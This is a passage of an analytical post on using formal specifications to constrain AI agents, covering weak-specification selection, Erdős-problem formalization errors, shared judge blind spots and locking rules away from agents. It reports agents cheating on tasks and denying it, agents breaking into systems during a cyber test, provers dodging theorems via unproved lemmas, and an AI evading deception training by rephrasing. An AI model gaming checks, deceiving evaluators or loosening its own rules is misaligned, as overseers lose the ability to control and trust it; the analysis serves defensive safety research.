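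Base rules work best where the harm is visible in a single action and hardly ever acceptable. They work less well where the harm comes from combining pieces of information. If an assistant handles 200 types of information, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, and the counselling example needs a rule about a group of three. People can't review a list that long. AI could suggest the dangerous combinations, but people would then have to trust that it hadn't missed any. A cruder rule could limit how many different facts any one recipient may learn, but it would also restrict the user's accountant.

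The rules are also limited to what the system can observe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment that the system records as within budget, although the service may have charged additional fees. If it did, the records would satisfy a base rule about spending, but the actual charge would violate it. Somebody has to establish that the records match what happened, and the parties have to agree in advance who is responsible if they don't.

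Each base rule added after an incident covers more harm, but it also has to be right in every situation, including those in which the user needs the address or diagnosis to be shared. With a few hundred such rules, people would be back to writing a general specification. A short list of narrow prohibitions avoids this, but it leaves most privacy protection to the translator.

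## What if the constrained system can influence its own specification?

Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they can be much more common among the specifications that pass verification than among those the translator writes. Calculations about base rules and local specifications usually don't account for this, because they treat errors as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. The problem gets worse if the AI system can influence its own specification.

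### Selection without a motive

Suppose a translator writes 1,000 specifications and 5% of them are too weak. A prover succeeds on 90% of the weak ones, because they require little, and on 20% of the faithful ones.

| | Written | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 50 | 45 |
| Faithful | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 235 |

Weak specifications make up 5% of those written but 19% of those proved (45 of 235). In general, if a share $w$ of the specifications are too weak, and the prover succeeds on a share $p_w$ of the weak ones and $p_f$ of the faithful ones, the weak share among the proved ones is

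$$\frac{w\,p_w}{w\,p_w+(1-w)\,p_f}$$

Nobody has to want a weak specification for this to happen. It only requires that people keep the successes and set the failures aside.

Retrying makes the effect stronger, even if a programmer added retries only so that the assistant would give up less often. Suppose the e-mail assistant's plan is unsafe, so it can't satisfy any faithful specification. If the software requests a new translation whenever verification fails, each attempt has a 4.5% chance (5% × 90%) of producing a weak specification that the plan satisfies. The chance that the plan has passed is 37% after 10 independent attempts and 90% after 50.

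The 5% figure is plausible. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including many open problems. An audit of 100 of them, mostly solved problems and simple tests, found 14 unfaithful: 3 were too weak, 4 were impossible to prove, and 7 had changed in meaning without becoming easier. Amster and colleagues cite a higher figure from a benchmark for verified programs, whose developers read their specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak.

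### Easier versions of Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI provers have attempted many of them in Lean. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a prover called Aristotle problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers and had been open for almost 30 years. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, responded in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum discussion started by Nguyễn (2025). He confirmed that the proof was correct, but explained that Erdős had published two versions of the problem. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the proof doesn't appear to settle it. Aristotle solved the easier one, which is in two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Erdős left out a condition in that version, and without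 it the answer follows from a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem.

The Lean statement also contained an extra assumption that didn't belong in the problem. This made the theorem weaker still, but Aristotle's proof didn't need the assumption. A judge comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text could have caught the extra assumption but not the missing condition, because the text lacked that condition too.

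Much can depend on the word "density" in Problem 741. Take a set $A$ of whole numbers, and let $A+A$ be the set of all sums of two members of $A$. If $A+A$ has positive density, can we split $A$ into two parts so that the set of sums within each part also has positive density? The density of a set is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. But the share among the first $N$ numbers may keep rising and falling as $N$ grows, so mathematicians distinguish exact density, which requires the share to settle to a limit, from upper and lower density, which measure its long-run highs and lows.

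*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, AlphaProof Nexus, first found a proof for exact density. The wording on the website then changed to "upper density", and the system solved that version too. The original sentence has three reasonable formalizations. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), the answer is no for exact density and yes for upper density, while the question for lower density is still open.

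People found these problems because they inspected the proofs. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect the results of automatic provers on its collection, they mostly find faulty statements. This is unsurprising given the selection formula. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5%. If only 3% of statements are weak, and a prover succeeds on 90% of those and 2.5% of the faithful ones, then slightly more than half of its proofs are of weak statements.

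The collection's maintainers have repaired 291 unfaithful statements. In 252 of these, the informal text was accurate and explicit, so a careful comparison could have exposed the error. In the other 39 (13%), the informal text itself was incomplete or wrong. A short safety intention probably leaves out much more than a published mathematical problem does.

Tsoukalas and colleagues took precautions when they had Gemini formalize 492 open questions about integer sequences. Before attempting a question, their system had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence, much as stored cases test a rule for the e-mail assistant. People then reviewed the results. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark based on the same questions, reports that the reviewers found no unfaithful statements among the 44 the system resolved. This is encouraging, but Tsoukalas and colleagues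 seem to count a question as resolved only if its proof passed the review, so we can't tell how many other proofs failed.

### Agents that gain from a weak rule

An agent rewarded for finishing tasks gains from a rule that lets it finish more of them. Current agents sometimes pursue the score over the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators scored the test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for the best model to 62.8% for the worst.

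Asking the agent whether it has behaved well isn't a reliable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

These tests didn't measure whether agents weaken their own safety rules, but there is some evidence from program verification. Amster and colleagues discuss AlphaVerus, a system that learns to write verified programs and searches for trivial programs that satisfy each specification. Without that search, a model rewarded for verified programs would learn to write weaker specifications. A similar test for the e-mail assistant would check whether a new rule permits an obviously bad plan, such as forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger.

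When translation errors are accidental, the average error rate is a good guide to the risk. But an agent that wants looser rules, and can predict which descriptions of a task lead to them, can choose one of those descriptions deliberately. Even a translator that is right 99% of the time may then give little protection, because the agent only needs to find one description from the other 1%.

### Shared blind spots

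A judge is supposed to catch the translator's errors, but the two may be the same model, or models trained on similar text in similar ways. An ambiguity that misleads one is therefore likely to mislead the other. If 100 of 1,000 specifications are unfaithful, a judge with claimcheck's error rates misses 12 of them, which make up about 1.5% of the specifications it accepts. If half of the unfaithful specifications come from misunderstandings that the judge shares, and the judge catches only 20% of that half, it misses 46 in total, and the share rises to 5.5%.

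If the agent is built on a similar model too, it may be good at guessing what both of them will overlook.

There is some indirect evidence on how much errors overlap. Amster and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges favour their own output, but in their own experiment, using Gemini 3.7 Flash both to write the back-translations and to judge them changed the score by at most 1.1 points. This gives some reassurance about using one model for both roles, but the researchers had planted the errors, so Gemini wasn't judging its own mistranslations. Newcomb and Ochoa, however, found that several models, including ones from different companies, misread the same requirement about a manual override, so choosing a judge from another developer may help less than one would hope.

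Researchers could measure the overlap directly by having several models translate the same intentions into specifications, asking people to label the errors, and comparing how often each judge misses errors from its own model and from other models. The test should include ambiguous intentions, where shared misunderstandings seem most likely.

Material surrounding the text being graded can also sway judges. In another study that Amster and colleagues cite, showing a judge an uninformative earlier score shifted its verdict. An agent that can attach an explanation to a proposed rule might influence the judge in the same way. It would be safer to show the judge only the rule, the user's words and independently verified facts about the situation.

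### Keeping the agent away from its rules

Defenders of local specifications have three main replies: use a separate model as the translator, restrict what it reads, and fix the specification before the agent acts. Conseca does all three. Its translator is a separate model that sees only trusted context and writes the policy before the agent acts.

Mathematicians already enforce the third rule strictly. In AlphaProof Nexus, the user marks which parts of a file the agent may edit, and a program checks that the theorem hasn't changed. Instructions alone would have been a poor substitute for this check. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into an unproved helper statement that restated the theorem, and kept doing so when the prompt explicitly told it not to. These attempts failed because the system rejects incomplete proofs.

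Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator, whose designers assumed that the prover might try to cheat. It accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to trusted copies. Checking the definitions is just as important for the e-mail assistant. The contacts formula permits mail only to the user's contacts, so an assistant that can add contacts can send mail to anyone without altering the formula.

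A user's contact list can't be fixed permanently, as the definition of a prime number can, because contacts change and somebody has to be able to update the list. The user could approve each new contact, but an assistant that suggests contacts still has some influence over what the rule permits.

Restricting what the translator reads leaves a similar gap. Conseca trusts the user's request, but the assistant may have suggested it. If the assistant offers to "deal with everything from the bank" and the user agrees, the translator receives the assistant's wording as a trusted instruction. It would be safer to label requests that the assistant suggested and have the translator trust their wording less than the user's own.

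When a policy has to change during a task, Progent requires approval for any change that loosens the policy, which is a sensible compromise. Developers should also count repeated requests for the same permission, because otherwise the agent can keep asking until someone approves.

Some specialists in verified software doubt that a locked statement and a strict checker are enough. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, they announce a bet that within a year, somebody will post an AI-written proof with a flaw that gets past Comparator and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to find. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong specification.

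### Systems that reshape themselves

Farr and colleagues make the opposite complaint in their MoSSAIC posts. They worry that safeguards are too fixed, because a safeguard designed for an AI system may stop working when the system changes. In an example they take from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, developers train an AI system to suppress deceptive thoughts. The system still has a goal that deception would serve, so it restates its problem in abstract terms that don't register as deceptive. Restating problems is a useful skill, so the developers can't simply train it away.

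They also describe a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Parts of the circuit were essential even though they weren't connected to the path between input and output, because they worked through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. An engineer who relied on the wiring diagram would have called those parts useless.

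Farr and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be able to adapt along with the systems they constrain, and they hope live theory will make this possible.

The argument is strongest against safeguards that depend on a system's internal structure. A filter on outgoing mail works the same way even if the assistant rearranges its internal representations. But the filter doesn't help if the assistant gains another way to send information, such as a shared calendar, so even boundary rules need updating when the system gets new tools. A proof also fails if the system exploits something the world model omits, as Thompson's circuit did.

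However, if a safeguard adapts to the assistant's behaviour, the assistant can also influence its rules by behaving differently. Farr and colleagues expect that a self-modifying system could outpace even AI-assisted efforts to align it, which would include live theory. It would be safer if an event outside the assistant's control, such as a developer installing a new tool, triggered the revision, and if the old restrictions stayed in force until someone had reviewed the new ones.

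### Is a general specification a safer target?

A general specification stays the same for months or years, which gives a capable system, or a person who wants to misuse one, time to find loopholes. A local specification may last only a few minutes, so there is less time to study it, but the translator that writes local specifications also stays the same. An agent that sees thousands of requests and the resulting rules can learn which kinds of request produce loose rules and exploit this in later tasks.

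Defenders can also take their time studying a general specification. *Formal Conjectures* runs provers on its own statements, treats suspiciously easy successes as possible errors, and has people with relevant expertise review every contribution. More than a third of the collection consists of simple test statements and basic facts that help show whether the definitions behave as intended. The process has also improved the original problems. Failed attempts to state one of them correctly in Lean revealed that the one-line question needed several extra conditions.

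If a general specification starts with 20 gaps and public testing closes 30% of the remaining ones each month, the expected number after a year is about 0.3. Real progress would probably be slower, because testers find the easy gaps first, but a repaired clause can stay repaired. Developers can retrain a translator after a mistake, but the new version may make different mistakes, and the public has no text to check.

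Public repair works well in mathematics partly because a flawed statement does little damage. A loophole in the rules for a DNA synthesizer could be catastrophic the first time somebody exploits it. Publishing a repair also reveals the loophole to attackers, who can use it against systems still running the old version. Developers of dangerous systems would therefore have to do most of the testing before release, using agents at least as capable as the one they want to constrain.

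A general specification benefits most from public review when it is short. Testers can thoroughly examine a rule such as "never send a password", although they also have to examine how the software recognizes a password. A complete formula for privacy would have far more gaps, and a capable agent needs to find only one. Against such an agent, a few well-tested base rules are probably safer than a complete general specification or local specifications alone, as long as the agent can't change the rules or the facts they depend on.
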